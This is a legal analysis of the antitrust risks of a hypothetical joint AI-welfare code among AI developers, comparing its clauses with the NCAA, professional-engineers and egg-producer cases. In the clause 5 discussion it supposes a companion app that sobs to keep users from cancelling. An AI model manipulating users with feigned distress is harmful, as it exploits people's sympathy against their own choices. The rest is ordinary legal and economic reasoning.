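Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* describes the car emissions case as the first in which the Commission found that collusion on limiting technical development amounts to a cartel. In a statement quoted in CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*, BMW called the case "uncharted territory" and objected that the Commission had calculated the fine as if for a classic cartel, although nobody had fixed prices or divided territories. The Commission reduced the fines by 20%, according to Kramer Levin's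 *Car Emissions Case*. BMW attributed the reduction to the unusual nature of the case, so companies that make a similar agreement now could hardly count on one.

The Commission's competition department wrote to the carmakers about eight other kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The companies had standardized the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, so that any bottle or pump would fit any car. They had developed software together, but each company configured it for its own models. They had written minimum quality requirements for parts, which any company could exceed. They could plan the supply of AdBlue together if they shared demand forecasts only in anonymous, aggregated form. They could also prepare a common position on future legislation, provided they did not use the discussions to coordinate what they sold.

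Engineers settled both the filler neck and the tank size as technical details, but only the tank size affected how well a car could clean its exhaust. The European Commission letter gives a department's opinion, not a formal decision, and an American court need not follow it. It is still a good model for anyone redrafting the example code, because it gives a reason for each kind of cooperation the Commission did not challenge.

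### What the cap would do to prices

Clause 6 cuts the number of subscriptions in the market by 10%, from 50 million to 45 million. The effect on price depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity customers buy divided by the percentage change in price. If the elasticity is minus 2, a 1% price rise makes customers buy 2% less. The price then has to rise by 10% ÷ 2 = 5% to reduce demand by 10%, which adds $1 to a $20 subscription.

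The elasticity is an assumption. At minus 1 the same cap would raise the price by $2, and at minus 4 by 50 cents. The calculation also treats demand as linear over this range. With a constant elasticity of minus 2, the price would rise by $1.08. Finally, it assumes that all developers charge the same price, that the service stays equally good, and that the signatories respond to the cap by raising prices. They might instead keep the price at $20 and use a waiting list or tighter usage limits. Customers would still be worse off, but a plaintiff would find the loss harder to measure.

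The most important assumption is that the firms outside the code, which have 10 million subscribers, do not expand. Each million subscribers they add takes 20 cents off the price rise:

| Subscribers added by outside firms | Fall in market output | New monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $21.00 |
| 2 million | 6% | $20.60 |
| 4 million | 2% | $20.20 |
| 5 million | None | $20.00 |

The outside firms would have to grow by half to cancel the price rise completely. They would need the computing capacity to do so and models that the signatories' customers regard as good substitutes. If the outside firms added 2 million subscribers, the signatories' 35 million remaining customers would overpay by $252 million a year, and trebled damages would be $756 million instead of $1.26 billion.

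Neither figure covers everyone who loses. In the case without expansion, 5 million people give up a service that was worth between $20 and $21 a month to them. Together they lose about $2.5 million a month, but they have no overcharge to recover because they never paid the higher price. The outside firms' customers do pay it, and American courts disagree about whether such customers can sue the members of a cartel.

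Expansion by outside firms would reduce the damages, but it would not make the cap legal under the per se rule. It would also defeat the cap's purpose, because if outside firms took on all 5 million customers, the market would run about as many models as before on other companies' computers. The cap reduces how much models run in total only by reducing what customers can buy, so the signatories cannot achieve their aim without causing the harm that antitrust law is concerned with.

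### The eight clauses, from lowest to highest risk

The ranking below assumes that all four developers have signed. Each redraft keeps as much of the clause's purpose as possible while lowering the antitrust risk.

| Clause | Risk | Reason | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Storing weights | Low | Customers lose nothing and storage is cheap | Set a minimum period, and leave the method and any later use to each developer |
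| 1. Common assessment method | Low | A shared test does not limit what anyone sells | Make the method a minimum, and let each developer run and publish other tests |
| 4. Leaving abusive conversations | Low | The change to the product is small | Require some way to leave, and let each developer decide when it applies |
| 2. Exchange of results | Middle | Results can reveal unreleased models and launch plans | Cover released models only, and publish the results |
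| 5. No acted distress | Middle | It removes a product that some customers want | Require a notice that the distress is simulated, and let each developer decide whether to sell |
| 7. Halt on releases | High | Competitors agree to delay new products | Each developer publishes its own result and decides alone whether to release |
| 8. Refusal to deal | High | Firms with 80% of the market shut out others | Delete it, and publish a list of signatories |
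| 6. Cap on running models | High | It cuts output directly and can raise prices | Offer a label for services that stay within a limit, with no limit on other services |

A low-risk clause can become high-risk if the signatories also agree on how to pay for it. In Felstead's example, developers promise not to undercut one another so that all can afford safety research, and a court could treat that promise as price fixing and condemn it under the per se rule. A joint decision to add a $1 welfare charge to every subscription would carry the same risk, even if all the money went to storing weights. Each developer has to decide for itself whether to absorb the cost or pass it on.

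Clause 5 is the hardest to classify. Its ban on acted distress would cover a deceptive companion app, but also a simulator for training crisis-line volunteers and a frightened character in a game, where every user knows the distress is an act. *California Dental* helps the signatories to the extent that the clause prevents deception. But a notice would deal with the deception and leave the simulator and the game on sale, so the signatories would have trouble explaining why they needed a ban.

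Felstead sees some hope for a release halt like clause 7, because an independent auditor and objective tests might help developers argue for the rule of reason, by analogy with industries whose products require cooperation. The analogy seems weak, because developers already release models without agreeing on when to stop. There is also no accepted test of AI welfare for an auditor to apply. Under the redraft, only public pressure would discourage a developer from releasing a model after reporting a bad result.

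The label proposed for clause 6 would also weaken the clause considerably, because models would run less only to the extent that customers chose the labelled service, perhaps at a higher price that each developer set for itself. But it would add an option to the market without removing any, and no signatory would have to turn a customer away.

Courts condemn only some group boycotts under the per se rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule when a buying cooperative expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. The four signatories have 80% of subscribers, so their position is weaker than the cooperative's, and it is weaker still if they also sell computing capacity or access to models that smaller firms depend on.

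Clause 8 would also make the cap more harmful. When the NCAA first restricted televised football in 1951, the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would broadcast all its home games. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the NCAA declared the university a member in bad standing, and the four colleges due to play there refused to come. Pennsylvania gave in. Firms outside the example code could undermine the cap, as Pennsylvania threatened to undermine the television plan, by supplying customers the signatories turn away. If the signatories cut those firms off from computing capacity, the firms cannot expand, and the price is more likely to rise by the full $1.

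## Testing whether AI welfare can justify a restriction

A court that applied the per se rule to the cap or the refusal to deal would not consider the developers' reasons for either. Under the rule of reason, the developers could offer a justification, presumably that a clause protects AI systems that might otherwise suffer. American courts have usually refused to weigh justifications of that kind, but they do consider evidence about what customers get. The developers therefore have a better chance of defending a welfare rule if they can show that customers want it than if they argue that it protects models.

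### The three steps of the rule of reason

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) sets out who has to prove what. American Express forbade shops that accepted its cards from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. The federal government and several states sued, and both sides agreed on a test with three steps:

| Step | Who has the burden | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
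| 1 | Plaintiff | The restriction has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market |
| 2 | Defendants | The restriction has a procompetitive rationale |
| 3 | Plaintiff | The defendants could reasonably get the same benefits by less anticompetitive means |

A plaintiff can meet the first burden directly, with evidence of lower output, higher prices or worse quality, or indirectly, by proving market power and offering some evidence that the restriction harms competition. The *American Express* plaintiffs relied on the higher fees that shops paid, and lost. The Court treated shops and cardholders as two sides of one market because every card payment needs both, so the plaintiffs had to show that the combined price to shops and cardholders was too high or that people made fewer card payments. Card payments had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. Plaintiffs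 who challenge an agreement between competitors have an easier task, since the Court noted that it had not needed a precise market definition in earlier cases of that kind.

Most plaintiffs in rule of reason cases fail at the first step, which is to show a substantial anticompetitive effect. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a group of professors' count that courts had decided 809 of 897 such cases since 1977 on this ground. A court would therefore probably uphold a clause that barely affects customers without considering AI welfare.

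*Alston* reached step 3. College athletes had challenged the NCAA's limits on what colleges could give them, and the NCAA replied that fans liked college sport because the players were amateurs. The trial judge found most of the evidence for this weak. The NCAA's only expert on consumer demand had studied no standard measure of it and had instead interviewed people the defense lawyers picked. Demand had also grown as the NCAA relaxed its limits. The judge did accept that unlimited payments unrelated to education might make college sport look professional and put some fans off. But nobody would mistake a graduate school scholarship or free tutoring for a professional salary. The NCAA could therefore keep its fans without restricting education-related benefits, so the judge struck down the limits on those benefits and left the others in place.

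The case also shows that the plaintiff has to identify a *substantially* less restrictive rule that would achieve the same benefit. Defendants need not choose the least restrictive rule that would work, because, as the Court observed, a skilled lawyer can always think of a less restrictive one. The NCAA lost because its limits on educational benefits were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary".

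If the plaintiff fails at the third step, some courts add a fourth and weigh the remaining harm against the benefit. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California said its precedents required this step, although it doubted the step was wise. *Buist v. Anthropic* is pending in that court's territory, so a judge there might have to weigh a developer's justification against a loss to subscribers.

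### The case against a welfare defense

Step 2 is difficult for the developers because their justification must be "procompetitive". In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a professional society's ethics code that forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

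The trial court had never decided whether price competition led to dangerous buildings, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not need an answer, because the rule of reason considers only a restriction's effect on competition. Despite the rule's name, defendants cannot use it to offer any reasonable argument for a restriction. The Court traced the rule to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case of 1711 about a man who sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer nearby. Local people lost a possible second baker, but without such promises a baker would have trouble selling his business for what it was worth. Courts can consider that benefit because it helps trade to work. They cannot accept a claim that society would be better off with less competition, since Congress has chosen competition and only Congress can make an exception.

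The Court accepted that competition may not be entirely conducive to ethical behavior, but held that this was no reason to do away with competition. This part of the decision applies even more directly to welfare than to safety.

That is a problem for supporters of a joint welfare standard, because they usually argue that a developer acting alone would lose customers to rivals that spend nothing on welfare. In court, this amounts to arguing that competition gives customers what they want and that the result is bad for the models. The NCAA made a similar argument in its television case. It said that limits on broadcasts protected attendance at live games, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because it rested on the assumption that live games were not attractive enough to survive the competition. Developers make the same assumption about their own product when they say that a humane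 chatbot cannot survive competition from an ordinary one.

A good cause does not help much either. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended people too poor to pay. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In September 1983, about 90% of them refused new cases until the city paid more. Within ten days, officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that the city would not have raised them without the boycott, and that poor defendants got better lawyers as a result of the increase. It still held that the lawyers had broken the law.

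The lawyers' boycott is probably the closest of these cases to a joint welfare standard. The city was the customer, and the boycott was supposed to help defendants, who paid nothing. The Court refused to count the benefit to them, even though they were human beings with a constitutional right to a lawyer. The lawyers also earned more from their boycott, and a judge would notice that each signatory of the example code would earn $2.5 million a month more under the cap if all four adopted it.

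*Alston* makes it difficult to confine the decision to per se cases on the ground that the lawyers had fixed a price. The NCAA said that it served higher education and was not an ordinary business. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case under the rule of reason, yet it cited both the engineers and the lawyers as examples of defendants who had asked for special treatment because of their social objectives and been refused. It told the NCAA to take the request to Congress, which has made exceptions for farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers.

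Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) drew the same lesson before *Alston*. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, they warned that courts had consistently rejected defenses based on safety and other public policies, but they also thought AI labs could lawfully work together in ways that benefit consumers.

### Three replies

**Universities and financial aid.** The decision most favorable to a social justification is *United States v. Brown University* (1993), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the eight Ivy League universities agreed in 1958 to give financial aid only to students who needed it and to use a common method to calculate need. They met once a year to agree on what to offer each student admitted by more than one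 of them. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* describes this as a conspiracy to restrain price competition for students on aid.

The Ivy League universities settled, while MIT went to trial and lost. In *United States v. Brown University*, the Third Circuit reversed, holding that the trial judge had not adequately considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications" and should have done a full analysis instead of a shortened one. Judge Weis, in a separate opinion, doubted that the Sherman Act covered student aid at all. He quoted Senator Sherman, who had seen no more reason to mention temperance societies in the statute than to mention churches or schools.

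Developers could cite *Brown* to ask for a full hearing, but it would not help them much beyond that. MIT and the government settled before a second trial, so no court decided whether the justifications were good enough. The students who gained from the aid were also the universities' customers, and MIT is a nonprofit. The four developers collect $9.6 billion a year from subscribers, so they do not look much like a noncommercial group.

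**Political boycotts.** The National Organization for Women urged groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. Missouri sued because its hotels and restaurants were losing business. In *Missouri v. NOW* (1980), a federal appeals court ruled for NOW, holding that the Sherman Act did not cover the boycott because it was an attempt to influence legislation. Two years later, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county.

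The trial lawyers relied on the Mississippi case and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the Mississippi residents were customers who wanted equal treatment and no special advantage for themselves, whereas the lawyers were competitors who would profit. It also refused to protect every boycott that rests on a sincere constitutional concern, because government contractors could then escape antitrust law by developing their own theories of what the government owed people. Developers who relied on a sincere concern about machines would have at least as much trouble. The Court's distinction does leave room for groups unlike the signatories of clause 8, who have competitors to injure and something to gain. If a group of universities and charities refused to buy from any developer without a welfare policy, it could argue that it had neither.

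The justification most likely to succeed rests on benefits to customers rather than the models' own interests. Subscribers cannot see how a developer treats its models, and any developer can claim to treat them humanely. If developers agreed on a test and let an outsider check the results, subscribers could tell honest claims from empty ones, and developers could compete on how they treat their models. *Professional Engineers* leaves room for this argument. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that ethical norms may promote competition, and said that the engineers' society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower guideline aimed at deceptively low bids.

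Suppose a welfare rule costs $1 per subscriber each month, and a developer that adopts it raises its price from $20 to $21. If subscribers value good treatment of models at $1.50 a month, they will stay, and the developer doesn't need its rivals' agreement. If they value it at 50 cents, they will leave for a rival. An agreement among all the developers would stop them from leaving, but only by making them pay $1 for something worth 50 cents to them. So customers who can see what they are buying gain nothing from a shared rule on how to treat models. A shared test and an honest label do help customers who would pay $1.50 but don't believe the developer's claims.

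A harder case is the subscriber who cares how all models are treated but realizes that her own $1 will change almost nothing. She might refuse to pay it alone but gladly pay if everybody did, and an agreement would then leave her better off. Economists look for such people with surveys of willingness to pay, which are more likely to be considered as evidence under EU law than under US law. An American judge would probably say that subscribers who feel this way should ask for legislation, because the agreement would also bind subscribers who don't.

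*Alston* is a good guide to the evidence developers would need. The trial court found that the NCAA had adopted its limits without reference to consumer demand, so developers should study demand before they write a standard and keep the results. A comparison of sales of a welfare-labelled service and an unlabelled one would persuade a judge more than interviews with people in the industry. The U.S. Supreme Court also warned that companies cannot "relabel a restraint as a product feature". That warning would apply to a "welfare-assured" chatbot if no signatory still sold an ordinary one.

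### A beneficiary outside every market

When a restriction harms people in one market and helps people in another, antitrust lawyers call the help an out-of-market benefit. The traditional American rule is that such a benefit does not count. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a bank merger in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) and to an agreement between supermarket chains in *Topco* (1972).

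The rule is less secure than it used to be. Brunell (2018) listed whether it still holds among the issues surrounding *American Express*, though he considered the ruling misguided and quite limited in scope. The U.S. Supreme Court counted cardholders' rewards in that case, but only after deciding that cardholders and shops belonged to one market. In *Alston*, the athletes sold their labor in one market and the fans who supposedly benefited were in another. A group that advocates antitrust enforcement argued that the judges should ignore the benefit to fans, but the athletes did not press the point and the Court expressed no view on it.

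Even if a court abandoned the rule against crediting benefits to buyers in a second market, AI welfare would still be hard to count, because a model does not buy or sell in any market. A developer also pays its model nothing and can run it without asking, whereas a card network has to set prices that keep both shops and cardholders willing to take part. This difference weakens any argument that the model and the user are two sides of a single market because a conversation needs both, as a card payment needs both a shop and a cardholder.

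The benefit has no market price either. If outside firms do not expand, the cap in clause 6 costs customers about $47.5 million a month, or $570 million a year, counting both the higher price and the loss to people who give up the service. A judge weighing the models' interests against this loss would need the probability that the models have welfare and the value of sparing them if they do. To justify the cap, that value would have to be at least $5.7 billion a year if the probability is 10%, or $57 billion if it is 1%. Neither economists nor philosophers have an accepted way to choose between those probabilities, let alone to put a dollar figure on sparing the models.

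It is also unclear whether the cap would help the models. Running a model less would help it if it suffers when it runs, but would deprive it of something good if it is as content as Anthropic's assessments suggested. The signatories would have to persuade a judge that models can fare well or badly and that they are now faring badly, and the main evidence would come from companies that trained the models and would profit from the cap. The models could not sue on their own behalf, because the Clayton Act lets a person sue over an injury to business or property, and an AI system is not a legal person and owns neither. Their lack of standing would not prevent a benefit to them from counting, but it means that no independent party has to appear on their behalf.

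A safety defense faces fewer of these problems. Developers can present some safety rules as improvements in quality, because a safer chatbot is a better product for its user. Other safety rules protect bystanders, who may not be customers, but courts routinely award damages for the kinds of injury involved. Felstead's main examples, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would hurt subscribers along with everybody else. Judges could accept that people were at risk without settling a philosophical dispute. Even so, the engineers lost when they argued that competition endangered the public.

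Developers might argue that welfare justifies a restriction better than safety did in the engineers' case. The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defense partly because it thinks competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, since buyers can choose among offers. That reasoning assumes that buyers care about the result. A model cannot choose another developer, so competition gives developers no reason to treat it well unless their customers care about its treatment. This argument is fair as economics, but poor defendants in Washington could not choose other lawyers either, and the Court applied the same reasoning to the lawyers who represented them. A lower court would probably feel bound to follow that decision.

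### What clauses 4, 5 and 7 would need

Clause 4, which lets models leave abusive conversations, should not need a welfare defense. The plaintiff would first have to prove substantial harm, and the signatories could answer with their own records of how many conversations the feature ends, how often it ends one by mistake (with a novelist writing a violent scene, for instance), and how many people cancel because of it. If 0.1% of their 40 million subscribers left, the signatories would lose 40,000 customers and $9.6 million a year in sales, or one thousandth of their revenue.

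If a judge did find substantial harm, the signatories could argue that the feature discourages users from producing harmful content, provided they had records showing this. They would then have to explain why they needed a single definition of abuse. A plaintiff could point out that Anthropic introduced its feature without a shared definition.

A challenge to clause 5, the ban on products that act out distress, would be more likely to get past step 1, because the plaintiff could name products that disappeared from sale. The welfare argument for the clause is also weak. A model that acts out distress may not feel any, so the clause helps models only indirectly, perhaps because people will take real signs of distress more seriously if they see fewer false ones.

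The signatories should argue instead that the clause protects customers from deception. Suppose a companion app sobs when a user tries to cancel. The useful evidence would be an experiment that shows some users, but not others, a notice that the distress is simulated. If 30% of users put off cancelling without the notice and 10% do so with it, the notice achieves two thirds of what a ban would. The signatories could fairly object that only a ban protects the remaining 10%, since a plaintiff's alternative has to achieve the same benefit. But a ban limited to sobbing at customers who want to cancel would also protect them, and would leave the crisis-line simulator and the frightened game character on sale.

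The engineers' rule had the same defect. It applied even to simple projects and expert clients. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever justify a rule by benefits other than competition. But he thought this rule "grossly overbroad", because it stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even if all of them had complete information about the job. A judge who shared Blackmun's view might consider the signatories' justification and still rule against them, because clause 5 covers users whom nobody has deceived.

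Clause 7, the halt on releases, may fall under the per se rule, in which case the signatories' evidence would be irrelevant. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff could show the harm directly. If the halt delayed an improvement by three months, and the improvement was worth $2 a month to each of the signatories' 40 million subscribers, the subscribers would lose $240 million in quality even though the price never changed.

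The signatories would then need to show a benefit to customers. They might argue that a model in distress works badly because it abandons tasks or behaves unpredictably. Proving this would be difficult but not absurd. They would need an indicator of distress that scientists had validated against failures customers care about, using results from several developers' models. If they succeeded, the plaintiff would ask why a developer needed a promise from its rivals before it held back a defective product. Each developer could publish its own result and let customers decide, which would be a much less restrictive way to give them the same information.

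The signatories would have to admit that customers might buy the model anyway. If so, the halt protects the model by overriding the customers' choice, which is not a valid defense under *Professional Engineers*. Better science about AI consciousness would strengthen the moral case for clause 7, but it would not give the clause the benefit to competition that present law requires.

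## What happened to animal welfare agreements in US courts

The closest American precedent for a joint AI welfare standard is a series of lawsuits against competing egg producers who agreed on welfare rules that gave caged hens more room. Buyers began suing in 2008, and juries had to decide whether the producers had also agreed to raise prices. Juries in Pennsylvania found for the producers in 2018 and 2019, and a jury in Illinois found against them in 2023.

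### The certification program

In the early 2000s United Egg Producers, a trade group, adopted welfare guidelines for caged hens. According to Cal-Maine Foods, the largest American egg company and later a defendant, the group was responding to public demand and based the guidelines on advice from an independent scientific committee. Producers that followed the guidelines could label their eggs "UEP Certified".

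Circuit Judge Jordan described the main rules in *In re Processed Egg Products* (2020), when the Pennsylvania litigation reached the Third Circuit. Producers had to put fewer hens in each cage and could not "backfill", or replace caged hens that had died. They could use the label only if all their eggs came from hens kept under the rules.

A hen house with 5 million square inches of cage floor holds 100,000 hens at 50 square inches each, but only about 83,300, or one sixth fewer, at 60. The producer would have to add a fifth more cage space to get back to 100,000. If 6% of the flock then dies at a steady rate and the producer cannot replace them, the house holds on average another 3% fewer hens.

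The 100% rule spread this effect across whole companies. A producer that wanted to sell certified eggs to one supermarket had to give more space to all its hens, including those whose eggs went to customers who had not asked for better treatment. The rule also had a legitimate purpose, because it stopped producers from advertising one spacious barn while crowding their other hens.

Some large egg buyers had encouraged such rules. McDonald's set cage-space requirements for its suppliers in 2000, and jurors at the 2019 trial heard that guidelines for hens already existed when United Egg Producers began work on its own, according to Law360's *Pa. Jury Fries Egg Price Fixing Conspiracy Claims* (2019). A common label also let stores promise better-treated hens without inspecting farms. But other buyers objected to the price, and twelve retail chains, including Kroger, Safeway and Walgreen, were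 among those that sued.

The buyers called the welfare rationale a pretext for cutting supply, according to Justia's *In Re Processed Egg Products* (2018), a summary of an earlier appeal. They argued that demand for eggs is inelastic, meaning that people buy nearly as many when the price rises. If the elasticity is minus 0.2, for example, a 1% cut in supply raises the price by 5% and the producers' total revenue by about 4%. Producers would then have a reason to shrink the flock even if they didn't care about hen welfare.

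### Pennsylvania

The buyers alleged a single conspiracy with three parts, of which the certification program was only one. Rose Acre Farms, the country's second-largest producer of shell eggs, had an answer to each:

| Part | What the buyers alleged | Rose Acre's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term measures | The trade group told members to slaughter hens early, make them molt early (molting hens lay no eggs) and hatch fewer chicks | These were only recommendations, and early molting can increase later egg production |
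| Certification program | Roomier cages and the ban on backfilling reduced the supply of eggs | Scientists designed the rules for humane reasons, and nothing limited how many hens a producer could own |
| Exports | Producers sold eggs abroad below the market price so that fewer remained at home | These were surplus eggs, and too few to affect prices for long |

Judge Gene Pratter ruled in 2016 that the rule of reason applied to the certification program. The program contained no express agreement to restrict supply, and a producer could always build more hen houses. There was also evidence that less crowded hens were healthier and laid more eggs, and that the total egg supply had risen. Neither side asked for a ruling on the exports or the early slaughter. The buyers chose to try all three parts together under the rule of reason.

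After a five-week trial in 2018, the jury found that Rose Acre had taken part in a single conspiracy to reduce supply, made up of all three parts. But it also found that the conspiracy had not restrained supply unreasonably, so Rose Acre won. The choice of legal test decided the case, because under the per se rule the finding that Rose Acre had joined a conspiracy would have been enough to make it liable. Law360's *Conspiracy For One Liability For None In Egg Antitrust MDL* (2018) reported that the buyers had claimed more than $1 billion, which trebling could have raised to $3 billion.

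The Third Circuit affirmed in 2020, holding that a court may choose a separate test for each part of an alleged conspiracy. Otherwise, Judge Jordan wrote, a plaintiff could get per se treatment for any number of defensible practices by adding one indefensible one. The court agreed that the certification program belonged under the rule of reason because its effect on the egg supply was uncertain. It added that the per se rule applies when competitors cut output *in order to* raise prices, and that the buyers had not proved this aim.

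Carstensen (2023), in *The Third Circuit's Scrambling of Precedent in Processed Eggs*, criticized the decision for applying the rule of reason to an agreement to limit production. The criticism has some force, since the jury had found a conspiracy to reduce supply, which is ordinarily illegal per se. But the buyers had never asked Judge Pratter to evaluate the exports and early slaughter separately, so the Third Circuit did not decide whether those practices would have been illegal per se. The case therefore offers little protection to developers who agree on an explicit cut in output.

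The retail chains also lost at a separate trial in 2019. Rose Acre's lawyer told the jury that the national flock had grown from 2002 onward and that egg prices had fallen to historic lows in 2006 and 2007. On appeal, the Third Circuit again held that the rule of reason applied.

### Illinois

Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé, which buy processed egg products, took their case to trial in Chicago in October 2023. The defendants were Cal-Maine, Rose Acre, United Egg Producers and the trade group that arranged the exports. Judge Steven Seeger applied the rule of reason to every alleged restraint, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2023), but the buyers still won.

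The jury found that the producers had exported eggs to reduce the domestic supply, according to BakeryandSnacks' *US jury awards 17.8m to food titans in egg price fixing case* (2023). The jury also found that they had limited the number of hens through cage space, early slaughter and a plan to cut the national flock by seven million. It awarded the buyers about $17.7 million. They had sought more than $110 million, according to Agri-Pulse's *Egg producers, trade groups liable for conspiracy, jury finds*. The buyers had claimed losses up to 2012, but Just Food quoted a Cal-Maine statement that any damages would be limited to 2004–2008.

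It is unclear how much the welfare program contributed to this verdict. Cal-Maine Foods maintains that the jury found the certified program was not a restraint of trade, whereas BakeryandSnacks lists cage space among the methods the jury identified. Both accounts could be right if the jurors thought the cage rule did harm only in combination with the other measures. Developers therefore cannot rely on the verdict as a ruling for or against welfare standards.

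On September 30, 2024, Seeger refused to overturn the verdict (Bloomberg Law, *Egg Producers, Trade Groups Denied Judgment in Conspiracy Case*, 2024). According to Cal-Maine Foods (2026), the final judgment that November was $43.6 million after trebling. Law360 put it at $53.3 million, about three times the jury's award. Kellogg's separate settlement with Cal-Maine may account for the difference.

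The defendants then asked again for judgment in their favor or a new trial. Cal-Maine's annual report of July 22, 2026 lists no ruling on that request and no decision on appeal. The court has suspended collection of the money in the meantime. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum, so they have agreed privately on how to divide it. Cal-Maine also settled a government investigation in June 2026, but the resulting Justice Department (2026) case was about manipulation of price benchmarks and did not challenge a welfare rule.

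### Why the juries may have disagreed

The 2018 and 2023 juries considered the same program under the same legal test, and both heard about the exports and the early slaughter. The drafting of the welfare rules and the scientists' advice therefore cannot alone explain why the juries reached opposite verdicts. Both mattered more to the choice of test, because they helped persuade Pratter that the program might benefit customers. Juries do not give reasons, so any explanation is partly a guess.

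One possible explanation is how Seeger framed the question of harm. He told the jury to decide whether a conspiracy had made the supply "lower than it otherwise would have been", an instruction the Justice Department later quoted. If the national flock grew from 280 million hens to 290 million but would have reached 297 million without the conspiracy, the buyers still lost the eggs of seven million hens, so evidence that the flock grew would not answer their claim. In Pennsylvania, Pratter had said that the buyers would need economic analysis to show such a shortfall.

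The Illinois buyers also had direct evidence of intent. Cal-Maine's chairman testified that he and executives of competing companies sat on trade association committees that urged the industry to reduce supply, according to Law360's case page, *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. et al v. United Egg Producers, Inc.* Before the trial, Seeger reviewed the buyers' evidence of a conspiracy and found that it met their burden. In federal courts in that region, such a finding lets the jury consider one conspirator's statements as evidence against the others. Intent alone was not enough, though, since the 2018 jury also believed that Rose Acre had joined a conspiracy to reduce supply.

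The exports and the early slaughter probably made the welfare rules look worse. Selling eggs abroad at a loss does not improve hens' welfare, and Rose Acre did not explain to the Third Circuit why the trade group had recommended early slaughter. A juror who decided that the trade group wanted to reduce the egg supply could easily have concluded that it chose the cage rules for the same reason.

Expert advice could not remove that suspicion. Seeger rejected the buyers' attempt to limit the testimony of Jeffrey Armstrong, an animal scientist who had led the trade group's scientific committee, but the jury still found for the buyers. Knowing how much space a hen needs gives a scientist no special knowledge of what company executives wanted.

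In a September 2023 pretrial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let the producers use evidence from after 2008 to show that the program later benefited competition, but not to disprove a conspiracy before then. Developers who adopt a welfare rule should therefore record their reasons at the time, because a study commissioned after a lawsuit begins will be weak evidence of why they acted.

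### What the egg cases mean for the example code

A plaintiff would probably present all eight clauses as one conspiracy, as the egg buyers did with the three parts of the conspiracy they alleged. The Third Circuit's ruling would let a judge assess the clause on storing weights separately from the cap on running models. But the 2018 egg jury still had to answer a single question about all three parts. The signatories would be safer if they put the low-risk clauses in a separate agreement and didn't discuss capacity in the meetings where they negotiated that agreement.

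The table applies the egg cases to every clause except the cap and the refusal to deal, which need more explanation.

| Clause | Closest feature of the egg cases | What the signatories should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common assessment method | The scientific committee's guidelines | Keep the scientists' written advice, and explain any departure from it |
| 2. Exchange of results | Rival executives on trade group committees | Exclude sales forecasts, planned capacity and launch dates |
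| 3. Storing weights | None, because it leaves customers with as much to buy | Adopt it separately from any limit on output |
| 4. Leaving abusive conversations | The ban on backfilling, whose effect on supply was uncertain | Measure how much service customers lose |
| 5. No acted distress | The certified label | Offer a label in place of a ban |
| 7. Halt on releases | The advice to hatch fewer chicks | Leave each developer to decide, since the halt directly delays new supply |

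Clause 6, the cap on running models, carries more antitrust risk than the egg producers' cage rule because it limits the total amount that the signatories may run, even if they buy more computers. The cage rule limited how many hens could share a cage, so producers could make up lost output by building more hen houses. This was one of the main reasons the Third Circuit refused to apply the per se rule.

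The signatories could make the clause more like the cage rule by regulating the conditions in which a model runs. Suppose they had evidence that models fare badly when a server handles too many conversations at once, and set a limit that reduced each server's capacity by 10%. Any developer could restore its output by running about 11% more servers. If all of the $15 cost of serving a subscriber were spent on computing, that cost would rise to about $16.67. Customers might pay more, but the signatories would not have agreed to serve fewer of them.

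This version would still carry some risk. If developers could not get more chips for a year, output would fall during that year, just as egg production falls until a producer finishes a new hen house. A plaintiff would look for emails in which executives welcomed the shortage. The redraft would help models if crowded servers harmed them, but not if they suffered whenever they ran, because the total amount of running could stay the same.

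The voluntary label suggested earlier for clause 6 should not include a version of the 100% rule. If a developer could use the label only by applying the limit to all its services, customers who wanted the unlimited service would have fewer places to buy it.

The defendants in Illinois emphasized that their program was voluntary and that some producers had not joined. Under Clause 8, the signatories could not make even that argument, because a firm that declined to sign would lose access to companies holding 80% of the market.

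Showing that a program was voluntary may not be much of a defense anyway. The *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), which the Justice Department asked to file after the verdict, argued that a voluntary program can still break the law, because companies may join willingly when they earn more by cooperating than by competing. It relied on *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), in which members of an association manipulated a vote to keep a rival's product out of an electrical code. The code was not binding, but many insurers, inspectors and distributors followed it, so the rival lost business.

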